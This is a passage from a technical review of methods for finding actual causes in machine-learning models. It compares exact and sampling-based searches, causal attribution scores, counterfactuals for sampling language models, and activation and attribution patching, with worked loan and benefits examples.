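Some models are random, so a single run can't show whether an intervention works. For these, Reyd and colleagues add a sampler (LUCB) that keeps a confidence interval for each intervention and reruns only those whose effect is still uncertain. This reduced the number of runs by up to 37% on the master-key model. The user must set a threshold for how often the outcome can still occur under an intervention that counts as having changed it. In random models where each variable had a 10% chance of taking a wrong value, lowering this threshold from 30% to 15% cut the share of models solved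 exactly from 70% to 37%.

### Gradient descent on causes

*Differentiable Causal Search* (Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi, 2026) replaces the search over sets with gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Gradient descent needs quantities that vary smoothly, so the method turns each yes-or-no condition into a score that measures the margin by which it holds. For instance, a risk score of 0.66 meets the condition "at least 0.5" by 0.16. The method also models an intervention as a shift added to a variable, instead of a value that overrides the variable's equation, and uses a relaxed form of minimality that favours shifting only a few variables. On synthetic graphs, it approximated the true causes to within about 5% on average and ran at least 60 times faster.

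Searching by gradient descent could be very useful for models too big for the other searches, but it can also miss causes. It can stop where no small shift helps, even though changing a different set of variables would alter the outcome. A set of small shifts may also stop working once each variable is limited to values it could really have. An average error of 5% doesn't measure how often an answer contains an unnecessary variable.

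### Ruling out many contingencies at once

CausEx_BaB, the exact method from Strobel and colleagues, also avoids trying every combination, but it discards a group of contingencies only after proving that none of them works. The name refers to branch and bound, a standard technique for searching a large space by bounding the results in whole regions of it. The method goes through candidate sets from smallest to largest, skips any that contain a known cause, and does the following for each of the others:

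1. Change the members of the set, and mark every other variable as undecided. An undecided variable may either follow its equation or stay at its actual value as part of the contingency.
2. Go through the causal model in order and give each variable an interval that covers both possibilities.
3. Pass these intervals through the network to get a lower and an upper bound on its output.
4. If every output within the bounds counts as the original outcome, prune the region, because no contingency in it can work. If none does, confirm the set as a cause.
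5. If the bounds are inconclusive, choose an undecided variable and split the region in two. The variable follows its equation in one half and stays at its actual value in the other. Return to step 2 for each half.

Step 2 needs versions of the logical operations that accept fractions. CausEx_BaB uses 1 − a for NOT, ab for AND, a + b − ab for OR and a + b − 2ab for ⊕. These agree with ordinary logic when a and b are 0 or 1, and their highest and lowest values always occur at the ends of the intervals. In step 3, the lowest possible weighted sum uses the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. A ReLU unit then replaces any negative bound with zero.

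Another applicant has U = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). He has a high income, negative cashflow, high expenses, no unsecured exposure and no guarantor, and his risk score is 0.66. To test whether negative cashflow is a cause, we set X₂ to 0. Income, expenses and the guarantor don't depend on cashflow, so they keep their values. Exposure (X₄) becomes (0 and 1) ⊕ 1 = 1 if it follows its equation, and stays at 0 if we hold it at its actual value. The interval for exposure is therefore [0, 1], and the bounds on the risk score fall on both sides of 0.5.

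We then split on X₄. If exposure follows its equation, the score stays at or above 0.5, and we prune that half. If exposure stays at 0, the score falls below 0.5. Negative cashflow is therefore an actual cause, with unsecured exposure as the contingency. High expenses are the only other cause. Changing them affects no other feature and lowers the score to 0.41, so we don't need to split.

To test whether income is a cause, the method starts with bounds of 0.08 and 1.00 on the score. After it splits on cashflow and expenses, all four regions have scores of at least 0.5, so income isn't a cause. The search examines seven regions instead of 16 contingencies. No contingency brings the score below 0.5, so the initial lower bound of 0.08 was very loose, and loose bounds force the method to keep splitting.

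Strobel and colleagues prove that CausEx_BaB returns every actual cause and nothing else, with a smallest contingency for each. In the worst case, it checks about twice as many regions as an exhaustive search checks combinations, and each region takes longer to check than a combination. It is faster only if it can prune early, which depends heavily on where it splits. It finished every 26-variable run when it split on the variable with the widest interval, but ran out of time on at least two-thirds of those runs with each of the six alternative rules.

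### How the exact and heuristic searches compare

Strobel and colleagues generated random causal models from AND, OR and NOT, and trained a network with 480 hidden units on the variables of each model. They counted the outcome as changed if the network's output moved by more than 0.3. For each number of variables, they ran every method nine times, on three graphs with three contexts each, and stopped any run after 180 seconds. Their rivals to CausEx_BaB were an optimized exhaustive search, a translation into an integer programming problem, and the 2025 workshop version of the heuristic search by Reyd and colleagues. The table gives median times in seconds:

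| Variables | CausEx_BaB | Exhaustive search | Heuristic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 37.1 |
| 20 | 5.8 | 92.0 | No run finished |
| 28 | 34.5 | No run finished | No run finished |

CausEx_BaB finished every run with up to 28 variables, two-thirds of the runs with 30, and none with 34. Integer programming failed on every run with 10 or more variables. Whenever CausEx_BaB and the exhaustive search both finished, they returned the same causes.

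The heuristic search was the fastest method up to 10 variables but then slowed sharply, which is surprising because polynomial running time was supposed to be its main advantage. Its time grew thirteenfold between 10 and 12 variables, while the number of combinations grew ninefold. A narrow beam wouldn't slow down that much, so the search probably ran with settings close to exhaustive. The benchmark is also a poor fit for ISI because the network takes every feature as input. Every feature therefore affects the outcome directly, and ISI's first subproblem already contains all of them. The comparison measures only speed, so it doesn't show how many causes a narrow beam would have found in the same time.

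CausEx_BaB can also be made approximate by limiting the size of the causes it looks for. With a limit of eight variables per cause, it finished nearly every run with up to 38 variables and one of the nine runs with 56. Everything it returns is still a minimal cause, but a limit of eight would have kept only 59% of the causes found in the unlimited runs. This seems a better kind of error than beam search's, because the user knows that the missing causes are exactly those above the size limit.

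Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, extend exact search to variables with more than two values. Their algorithm starts from the changed outcome and works backwards to the combinations of values that could produce it. It can then check a candidate by looking it up, without trying each alternative value. CausEx_BaB was already guaranteed to find all actual causes and nothing else for binary variables, although Woydt and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first with that guarantee. Their algorithm is practical for up to 15 variables.

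### What it costs to assume independence

To measure the effect of ignoring how inputs affect one another, Strobel and colleagues ran CausEx_BaB twice on each random model, once with the causal graph and once with all its edges removed. Without the edges, it recovered only 33% of the true minimal causes. It also reported 59% more causes than actually existed, and the reported causes were 20% larger on average. About 74% of the reported causes would change the outcome but contained unnecessary variables, as in the loan example.

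The case study concerns the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. A network flags households whose benefits may be wrong, so that officials can review them. It uses 20 binary features, ten of which follow from the others under federal regulations. For example, whether a household has an elderly or disabled member follows from two other features, which record whether it has an elderly member and whether it has a disabled one. If the search treats the features as independent, it can change the combined feature without changing either of the other two, which is a contradiction.

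The flagged households in the test data had only 11 distinct profiles, and CausEx_BaB explained each in about 4.6 seconds. The median number of causes was 23 with the regulations and 50 without them. Of the 1,118 causes found without the regulations, 14.8% exactly matched a cause found with them, and Strobel and colleagues classify 14.9% as spurious.

A set of features is "spurious" here if changing it no longer removes the flag once the dependent features have been recalculated. But Halpern's definition allows a contingency that holds every other feature at its actual value, and the network then receives exactly the same input as it did in the independent search. So every set found under independence still passes the counterfactual test (AC2) and contains at least one actual cause. In the loan example, the pair of expenses and exposure would count as spurious, because changing both makes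 cashflow negative, which keeps the applicant at high risk. Yet the pair is an actual cause when cashflow is held at its actual value.

By Halpern's definition, then, assuming independence produces sets that are too large and misses smaller ones, but every set it produces contains a cause. The 14.9% is how often someone would follow the explanation and find that it didn't work. A household or a caseworker probably cares about that, but it is not the standard that CausEx_BaB guarantees.

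Using the causal model doesn't rule out all impossible combinations of feature values either. A contingency may hold "elderly or disabled member" at "yes" while the search changes both features that define it to "no". Strobel and colleagues acknowledge a related problem: a cause may include a feature that nobody can change directly, such as eligibility. Forbidding contingencies that contradict a definition would help, but it would also change which sets count as causes.

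The network was right 62.8% of the time, barely better than the 60.3% from always predicting the more common result. Its low accuracy doesn't affect the comparison, since the task was to explain what the network did. The causes explain why the network flagged a household, but they are poor evidence of why the household's benefits might be wrong.

### When the causal graph is known, binary and small

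Given these results, there is little reason to approximate the search for causes when a model has up to about 28 binary features. The size of the network hardly affects the running time. With 10 variables, the median time for CausEx_BaB rose only from 3.9 to 4.4 seconds as the number of hidden units grew from 96 to 8,160. The number of features is what limits the search, and many loan or benefits models could fit within the limit if someone reduced each feature to a yes or a no. But that reduction is itself an approximation. If a model records only whether income is high, an applicant can't learn from it how much more she would have needed to earn.

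An error in the causal graph can reduce accuracy more than a crude search does. On the 300 random models from Reyd and colleagues, exact ISI found the right causes every time with the correct graph. When they removed up to one parent from each variable in the graph, it succeeded in only 40% of the models, compared with 59% for a beam of 4, which doesn't use a graph. Adding one or two false parents to each variable only increased the number of runs. So if experts using ISI aren't sure whether one feature affects another, including the edge is safer than leaving it out.

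Even this experiment tested an easy case, because the equations stayed correct and only ISI's map of them was wrong. In practice the equations may also be wrong, and then an exact method returns the exact causes in the wrong model. The proofs for CausEx_BaB assume a correct causal model. A bank that wants to explain its decisions has to build that model, and its mistakes in doing so could easily matter more than any accuracy it loses by using a narrow beam.

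### Explaining a sequence of decisions

A planning system avoids part of this difficulty because its designers wrote down the model it uses to choose actions. Suppose a passenger wants to know why a self-driving car waited behind a truck. The car may be using a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states, the actions, the rewards, and the probability that each action leads to each new state (the transition probabilities). In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) turn the calculation of the best policy into a structural causal model. They can then test whether the car waited because of the current state, the rewards or the transition probabilities, and put the answer into a sentence template.

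Their algorithm, MeanRESP, assigns responsibility to these variables either exactly or by sampling. Nashed and colleagues derived error rates for the sampled version and measured how fast it converged in practice. They also proposed several measures of the distance between an approximate explanation and the exact one, because they found it hard to devise a single adequate measure. For example, an approximation might name the right variables in the wrong order, or get every score nearly right and still put the wrong variable at the top. If a passenger hears only the top reason, the second error would change what they hear, but the first would do so only if it also changed the top variable.

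In a user study, people preferred these causal explanations to those from existing heuristic methods. That is encouraging, but people can prefer an explanation without being able to tell whether it is accurate, so the study can't replace the comparison with exact answers.

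## Averaging over counterfactuals instead of searching for one

Under Halpern's definition, one contingency is enough to make a fact a cause, however odd or hard to find that contingency is. An alternative that avoids searching for one is to sample many counterfactual cases at random and estimate how often changing the fact changes the outcome.

### Potential outcomes and three probabilities

In statistics, a patient's potential outcomes are what would happen to her with a treatment and without it. The treatment's effect on her is the difference between the two, but nobody can observe both. A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing groups, which gives the average effect of a cause. A patient who took a drug and recovered may instead want to know the cause of an effect, that is, whether she would have recovered anyway. The trial can't settle this, because a drug that helps some patients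 and harms others could have the same average effect as one that helps fewer and harms none.

Judea Pearl, who developed the earlier definitions of actual causation with Halpern, defined three probabilities for questions like hers. Let c be the cause, c′ its alternative, y the outcome, and Y_c the outcome after an intervention that sets C to c:

- Probability of necessity: PN = Pr(Y_c′ ≠ y | C = c, Y = y). Where the cause and the outcome both occurred, this is how often removing the cause would have changed the outcome.
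- Probability of sufficiency: PS = Pr(Y_c = y | C = c′, Y ≠ y). Where neither occurred, this is how often adding the cause would have produced the outcome.
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = Pr(Y_c = y and Y_c′ ≠ y). This is how often the outcome would occur with the cause and not without it.

Take A = 1 as the cause of an output of 1 in the majority classifier, with all eight inputs equally likely. A and the output are both 1 on (1,1,1), (1,1,0) and (1,0,1). Setting A to 0 changes the output to 0 on the last two, so PN = 2/3. A and the output are both 0 on (0,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Setting A to 1 changes the output to 1 on the last two, so PS = 2/3. The output equals A whenever B and C differ, which is half the time, so PNS = 1/2.

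Someone who could see only A and the output couldn't work this out, even if she set A herself by tossing a coin. She would learn that the output is 1 in 3/4 of cases when A is 1 and in 1/4 when A is 0. Another classifier, which outputs A but reverses it when B and C are both 1, gives exactly the same figures. For that classifier PNS is 3/4, and PN and PS are both 1. If p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the outcome with and without the cause, an experiment of this kind shows only that

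max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

Here the bounds are 1/2 and 3/4. An extra assumption can determine PNS exactly. For example, if setting A to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0, PNS equals the lower bound.

With a network, we can run the same input with A set to 0 and again with A set to 1, and see both potential outcomes. We can then compute PNS by counting, or estimate it by sampling if there are too many inputs to count. We still need equations for the inputs if they affect one another. If the model picks its outputs at random, the problem of observing both potential outcomes together partly returns.

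### The bank that never looked at Alice's credit

PN also has a weakness that it shares with the but-for test. To illustrate it, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe a bank that checks credit only for men and refuses everyone else. The bank refuses Alice, a woman with bad credit. The model has three equations:

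- Checked = male
- Failed = checked and bad credit
- Loan = male and not failed

If we change only Alice's gender, she fails the credit check. If we change only her credit, it is never checked. Neither change gets her the loan, so neither feature passes the but-for test. But Alice did not actually fail a check. If we hold that fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, whereas changing her credit doesn't get her the loan under any contingency. Her gender is therefore an actual cause of the refusal and her credit isn't, just as Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's didn't.

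SHAP, a widely used attribution method, takes the difference between a model's output for one input and its average output, and uses Shapley values to divide it among the features. The bank lends to exactly those men who have good credit, so if men and women, and good and bad credit, are equally common, it approves a quarter of applicants. Alice's rejection is therefore 1/4 below the average, and SHAP attributes 1/8 to her gender and 1/8 to her credit. Given only the two features and the decision, SHAP has little basis for any other split, because the features play identical roles in the bank's rule.

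The variable "failed" separates them, so the causes depend on the choice of variables, as they did with the majority classifier's hidden units. If we replace "failed" with "passed" (checked and good credit), and the bank lends to anyone who passed, its decisions stay the same but the actual cause becomes gender and credit together. Someone who wants to blame the bank's treatment of women therefore has to know, or assume, how the bank reaches its decisions as well as what it decides.

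To compare their method with PN and PS, Urbaniak and colleagues make the example probabilistic. The bank now checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and still refuses anyone it doesn't check. Men who fail the check get the loan 5% of the time, and women who pass get it 90% of the time. As a man with bad credit, Alice would have got the loan with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. As a woman with good credit, she would have got it with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. These are the PNs of her gender and her credit, and since PS is 1 for both, they are also the PNSs. Both measures are therefore four times as high for her credit as for her gender. SHAP also gives credit the higher value, 0.174 compared with 0.107 for gender.

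Causal SHAP sets the known features by intervention instead of conditioning on them. It gives the same scores here, because neither feature affects the other. Adding "failed" as a third feature doesn't help much. Causal SHAP still ranks Alice's credit first, and it can't compute scores for Bob, a man who failed his check, because the calculation uses an undefined quantity, the approval rate for people with good credit who failed.

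PN does badly here partly because the figures above use Alice's gender, her credit and her refusal, but not the fact that the bank skipped her check. If we include that fact, and use one random draw to decide both whether the bank would check her as a woman and whether it would check her as a man, the PN of her credit falls to 0 and that of her gender is 0.044. PN now puts the two causes in the right order without any contingency. But a PN of 0.044 still implies that her gender hardly mattered. The value is so low because as a man she would almost certainly have failed the check.

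One of Urbaniak and colleagues' objections to SHAP seems unfair if the aim is to explain a model's output. In their example, X affects M, M affects Y, and a model is given M and Y and predicts X. Causal SHAP gives M all the credit for the prediction, which they count as an error because M doesn't cause X. But M does cause the prediction, and it is the only input the model uses.

### Probabilistic Causal Impact

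Urbaniak and colleagues call their own method Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI). It keeps Halpern's contingencies, but averages over them instead of looking for one that works. The user supplies a distribution Γ over pairs of a candidate set and a contingency, a distribution Δ over alternative values for the candidates, and a scoring function. To score a variable X, the estimator repeats these steps:

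1. Draw the background factors at random.
2. Draw a candidate set C that includes X, and a contingency T that doesn't overlap with it, from Γ.
3. Draw alternative values for C from Δ.
4. Run the model with C and T at their actual values, and call the outcome Yˢ.
5. Run it again with the same background factors and T still held, but with C at the alternative values. Call this outcome Yⁿ.
6. Score the two outcomes.

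The estimator averages the scores and multiplies the result by the probability that Γ includes X in the candidate set. For a yes-or-no outcome y, a draw scores 1 if Yˢ = y and Yⁿ ≠ y, and 0 otherwise. The exact score is then

PCI(X) = Σ Γ(C, T) × Pr(Yˢ = y and Yⁿ ≠ y),

where the sum covers all pairs in which C includes X. With one binary candidate and no contingencies this is PNS, so A scores 1/2 in the majority classifier. Like Halpern's goodness (α, β), PCI covers both necessity and sufficiency, but it combines them in a single number. For a numerical outcome the suggested score is |Yⁿ − y| − |Yˢ − y|, which is high when changing the candidates moves the outcome a long way and restoring them brings it back.

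For a numerical candidate such as income, we have to decide how much an alternative value must differ from the actual one. Urbaniak and colleagues suggest drawing alternatives from the model's own distribution but leaving out values within ε of the actual one. If the variable has a standard normal distribution and its actual value is the mean, ε = 0.5 leaves out 38% of the distribution.

For Alice, the candidate set is her gender, her credit or both, and the contingency either holds "failed" at its actual value or holds nothing. Each of the six pairs has probability 1/6. The table gives the probability that she gets the loan:

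| What we change | Nothing held | "Failed" held at its actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.045 | 0.71 |
| Credit | 0.18 | 0 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.71 |

PN uses only the top two entries of the "nothing held" column. PCI adds up the entries in which a feature changes and divides by six, so gender scores 0.394 and credit 0.298. Without the contingency, credit would come first. (Urbaniak and colleagues print 0.263 and 0.199. These are two-thirds of the values that their definition gives, because they average necessity and sufficiency separately and then multiply. The order is the same.)

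The average can also weight contingencies by how ordinary they are. Suppose someone drops a lit match beside a petrol pump and starts a fire. Someone else drops one two hundred feet away, and it sets light to the tail of a squirrel, which runs to the petrol station and starts a fire there. Both matches are actual causes of a fire. A Γ that gives little weight to freak contingencies like the squirrel would assign the second match less responsibility, as most people probably would.

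But the average also depends on how finely the model describes events, which seems a serious weakness. In the model of Suzy and Billy, a contingency can hold Suzy's hit, Billy's miss, both or neither fixed at their actual values. Changing Suzy's throw saves the bottle under only one of these four contingencies, the one that holds only Billy's miss fixed. If we add a variable for Suzy's stone being in the air, holding it fixed also keeps the bottle broken, so changing her throw saves the bottle under only one contingency in eight. Each further step we add to the stone's path halves this fraction, although nothing about her throw has changed.

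Something similar happens in one of the paper's own examples, in which a desert traveller has two enemies. One poisons his water, and the other shoots a hole in his canteen. In the version where the poison kills him first, the poisoner scores 1/3. Urbaniak and colleagues then make the poison fatal only one time in ten, add a variable for whether it was fatal, and consider a case where it was. The poisoner's score falls to 5/24, which they take to show that PCI assigns less responsibility to an unreliable cause. But the calculation assumes that the poison worked, so it never uses the one-in-ten figure. Adding the same variable would lower the score just as much for a poison that always kills.

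### When a positive score means an actual cause

Urbaniak and colleagues prove a link to Halpern's definition for a single context. Add up the contributions of one candidate set over all contingencies. The total is positive exactly when the set meets conditions AC1 and AC2, under these assumptions:

- Γ gives a positive probability to every non-overlapping pair of a candidate set and a contingency.
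- Δ gives a positive probability to every combination of alternative values.
- No candidate is completely determined by the others.
- If the variables are continuous, the equations are continuous too, and the changed outcome doesn't fall exactly on the boundary between "same" and "different".

PCI leaves out minimality (AC3), so it can give a positive score to a variable that is not an actual cause. In the original bank example, which is deterministic, Alice's credit is not an actual cause of anything. PCI still gives it a score of 1/3, against 1/2 for her gender, because changing both features together gets her the loan. To recover the actual causes, we have to keep only the sets that have a positive total and contain no smaller set with a positive total. This filter works on sets instead of single variables, so it brings back part of the search that PCI was meant to avoid. A user could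 also limit Γ to one candidate at a time. Alice's credit would then score 0, but so would any cause that consists of several changes.

The set with the highest score may not be the actual cause. Suppose the output is 1 when A or B is 1. On the input (1,1), the actual cause is A and B together. But if Γ favours smaller sets and we average over all the inputs, A alone scores higher than the pair.

### How far sampling gets

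Urbaniak and colleagues first tested PCI on a synthetic model that contains the standard patterns: causes that are each sufficient alone, a cause that preempts another, and an irrelevant variable. PCI agreed with actual causality on all ten comparisons. For instance, it scored the active cause above the preempted one, and its score for the irrelevant variable was within sampling noise. The result is useful evidence about textbook cases, but it doesn't measure how often PCI would agree with actual causality on an arbitrary model.

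They then enlarged the stone-throwing example and gave each method 60 minutes. Exact enumeration ran out of time at about 17 variables, while a version of PCI that scores only necessity continued to somewhere between 73 and 145 variables. It made the correct attribution more than 85% of the time up to about 60 variables, or up to 89 according to another passage. But enumeration is a weak baseline. CausEx_BaB found every cause in under three minutes on different models with 28 binary variables. The benchmark also suits sampling, because a contingency that works still works when more variables are added to it.

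PCI can also handle outcomes that the exact methods can't. In a simulated epidemic with a lockdown and a mask policy, the but-for test couldn't distinguish between the two policies as causes of the peak infection level. PCI assigned the lockdown about twice as much responsibility as the mask policy, and ranked it higher in 18 of 20 simulated epidemics.

The largest test used a deployed automated valuation model, trained on millions of data points. SHAP assigned nearly all the responsibility to a few variables close to the final valuation, while PCI spread it over the variables that affect them. The variables are undisclosed because of a confidentiality agreement, and the correct scores for this model are unknown. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that the test shows PCI can run at this scale but doesn't show that its scores are correct.

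They also acknowledge that sampling can take as long as enumeration in the worst case. If only one contingency out of 2ⁿ reveals a cause, and all are equally likely to be drawn, the estimator needs about 2ⁿ draws on average to find it, or about a million with 20 variables. Irrelevant variables make this easier, because holding them fixed changes nothing. If 15 of the 20 are irrelevant, at least one contingency in 32 works. But even unlimited sampling wouldn't help a user who wants to know about rare contingencies. A cause that shows up under one contingency in a million has an exact score of about one in a million, which most users would read as zero.

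### Influence measures built from minimal causes

The residual score for Alice's credit comes from counting sets that are larger than necessary. Viswanathan and Zick (2021), in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, avoid this by finding the minimal causes first and then combining them. They start from Halpern and Pearl's account of explanation, derive axioms that a causal measure of influence should satisfy, and show that different sets of axioms lead to different measures:

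- The responsibility index gives a feature 1/k if its smallest minimal cause has k members.
- The Holler–Packel index counts the minimal causes that include the feature.
- The Deegan–Packel index also adds up the minimal causes that include the feature, but a cause with k members counts only 1/k.

The last two come from the study of voting power. To see how the measures differ, take a classifier that outputs 1 when A is 1 and either B is 1 or both C and D are. If all four inputs are 1, the minimal causes are A alone, B with C, and B with D. The table gives the scores before any rescaling, with Shapley values for comparison:

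| Input | Responsibility | Holler–Packel | Deegan–Packel | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7/12 |
| B | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| C or D | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |

A ranks first on responsibility, B ranks first on the Holler–Packel index, and they tie on the Deegan–Packel index. The axioms show what a user accepts by choosing one of these measures, but they don't determine which input mattered most. Viswanathan and Zick also define causes without contingencies. Under that definition, the only minimal cause of Alice's refusal is her gender and credit together, so all three measures score the two equally, as SHAP does in the original bank.

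### Language models that sample their output

A language model usually computes a probability for each possible next token and then picks one at random according to these probabilities. This makes it hard to define what the model would have answered to a different prompt. Suppose it answers "yes" to a question with probability 0.3, and to a reworded version with probability 0.4. If we ask the original question and get "yes", these probabilities don't determine whether the model would have answered "yes" or "no" to the reworded one.

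Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question whenever a random number r, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, is below 0.3, and it has just answered "yes". If it answers "yes" to a reworded question when r is below 0.4, its answer to that wording would certainly still have been "yes". If it instead answers "yes" to the reworded question when r is at least 0.6, its answer would certainly have been "no". Both rules give "yes" to the reworded question 40% of the time, so both fit the same observed probabilities. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) uses a similar example to show that the probabilities alone may not constrain the counterfactual at all.

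Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. deal with this by using the Gumbel-max sampling rule, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. They then reuse the same random numbers for the new prompt. This guarantees counterfactual stability, which means that another answer can replace the actual one only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the actual answer's. In the example, "yes" became more likely and "no" less likely, so the answer stays "yes".

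Beckers argues that we should treat the model as truly random and run it again on the new prompt, which gives "no" with probability 0.6. On this view, an observed answer gives information only about the prompt that produced it, because every token depends on all the text before it and a new prompt changes the conditions for every token in the answer. Modelling the computer's actual random number generator instead could make the counterfactual answer depend on when we asked, since the generator may depend on the time of day, and that isn't what we want to know. Running the model again also works with commercial models whose sampling the user can't control.

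Beckers also shows that Gumbel-max, besides guaranteeing stability, can change the probabilities of answers that stability allows. In one example, two answers remain possible under the new prompt, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Stability excludes neither, but Gumbel-max changes the probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65. Running the model again and discarding the unstable answers gives stability without this side effect.

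For explanations, Beckers prefers fresh randomness, because reusing the old randomness tends to produce answers close to the original, which makes it harder to find prompt changes that matter. But fresh randomness can make irrelevant changes look important. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 uniformly at random, whatever the prompt's wording. If we reword the prompt and run the model again, the number will differ 99.9% of the time, even though the wording had no effect. It seems better to compare the probability of the original answer under the two prompts. Here it is 1/1,000 both times, which correctly shows no effect. This comparison doesn't depend on how the computer samples, and it is practical for short answers such as multiple choice. Any particular long answer is too rare for this, so one would have to compare the probability of some property of the text, such as whether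 it recommends a loan.

PCI needs a similar choice, because it uses the same random draw in both runs. The table for Alice assumes that the bank draws one number between 0 and 1, and checks a woman if the number is below 0.2 and a man if it is below 0.9. If the bank instead checked a man when the number is at least 0.1, it would still check 90% of men, but both entries of 0.71 would rise to 0.805. Alice's gender would still come first, but we couldn't tell from any record of the bank's decisions which rule it uses.

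## Estimating the effects of a network's internal components

Most of the methods so far explain an output in terms of its inputs. The same kind of test works on internal activations, but a language model has too many components and connections to test each one separately. Researchers therefore usually estimate the effects from gradients.

### Patching one activation

Patching replaces an activation with its value on another input. A common test case, indirect object identification (IOI), uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the counterfactual prompt, Mary gives the apple, so the answer is "John". We run the model on the counterfactual prompt, save one component's activation, and then run the original prompt with the saved activation in place. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats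 the network as a structural causal model and patching as an intervention on one of its variables.

Let M be a number that measures the output. For IOI it is usually the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" before the model turns scores into probabilities. If a component's activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on the counterfactual one, the effect of patching it is

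Δ = M(a′) − M(a),

where the model recomputes all the later layers. Researchers also patch in the other direction, copying an activation from the original ("clean") run into the counterfactual ("corrupted") run. They then often report the share of the difference that the patch recovers:

recovery = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted).

Testing n components takes n runs for each pair of prompts, plus one run on each prompt to save the activations. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is very small by current standards, has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and one MLP, which processes each token separately. Testing these 156 components takes 158 runs per pair. Testing the connections between components takes far more runs because there are so many of them: every component adds its output to a running sum (the residual stream)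 that all later components read. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections if we count a head's three inputs separately, so testing each one on 1,000 pairs of prompts takes over 32 million runs.

### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians use mediation analysis to separate the routes by which a cause acts. Suppose a drug prevents heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure. Its indirect effect is the change in heart attack risk if we withheld the drug but set the patient's blood pressure to what it would have been with the drug. Its direct effect is the change in risk if we gave the drug but kept blood pressure at what it would have been without the drug. Patching a component measures the indirect effect that changing the prompt has through that component.

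In the earlier majority network, hidden unit P is 1 when exactly two inputs are 1, and hidden unit Q is 1 when all three are. If the input changes from (1,1,1) to (0,1,1), P rises to 1, Q falls to 0, and the output stays at 1.

| Unit | Indirect effect: keep (1,1,1) and patch the unit | Direct effect: change to (0,1,1) and hold the unit |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | −1 |
| Q | −1 | 0 |

The total effect is 0, but neither row adds up to 0, because P and Q can each keep the output at 1 without the other. Holding P at 0 while changing the first input is the contingency that made A = 1 an actual cause in this network. Under Halpern's definition, an input's value can therefore be a cause through a direct effect even when the total effect is zero.

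The effect of patching also depends on its direction. Patching Q from 1 to 0 on (1,1,1) changes the output, but patching it from 0 to 1 on (0,1,1) does not, since P is already 1. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) shows the same problem in real circuits, where the effect of intervening on one pathway can depend on another pathway into the same component.

### Every effect from one gradient

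Attribution patching avoids the separate runs by assuming that M changes in a straight line between a and a′. The gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which M changes with each number in a, so a first-order Taylor expansion gives

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a).

One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives ∇M(a) for all of them. These three passes replace 158 runs. The same three passes are enough to estimate the effects of connections between components. A component's output is one term in the sum that later components take as input, so we estimate a connection's effect by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. This version is called edge attribution patching (EAP).

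According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), the largest part of the error is normally ½δᵀHδ, where δ is a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The estimate is good when M is nearly linear over the whole change, but can be very bad otherwise. Suppose the output is σ(10a), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and a moves from 1 to 0. The output falls from 0.99995 to 0.5, a change of about −0.5. But the slope at a = 1 is only 0.00045, so attribution patching estimates a change of −0.00045, which is about 1,100 times too small. Adding the second-order term only brings the estimate to −0.0027, because the curvature at a = 1 is also tiny. If a moves from 0 to 1 instead, the starting slope is 2.5 and the estimate is five times too large.

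Attention heads have similar flat regions. A head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights sum to 1. If a token's weight is 0.001, its gradient is tiny, and its underlying score must rise by about log(1/0.001) ≈ 6.9 before the weight becomes large. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) derives this threshold.

The accuracy of attribution patching varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared its estimates with exact patching in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for π0.5. So it seems unwise to rely on attribution patching in a new model without checking some estimates by exact patching. A few checks may be enough, since the errors can be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found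 that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, and that a component's error on one set of prompts strongly predicted its error on another.

### Averaging gradients along a path

The total change in M is exactly the gradient averaged over the path from a to a′, multiplied by the change in a:

M(a′) − M(a) = (a′ − a) · ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + t(a′ − a)) dt.

In practice we average the slope at a few points. For σ(10a), the slopes at a = 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 average 0.499, which gives an estimate of −0.499, almost exactly the right answer. The choice of points matters when there are so few. The estimate is −0.25 with a = 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and −0.75 with a = 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

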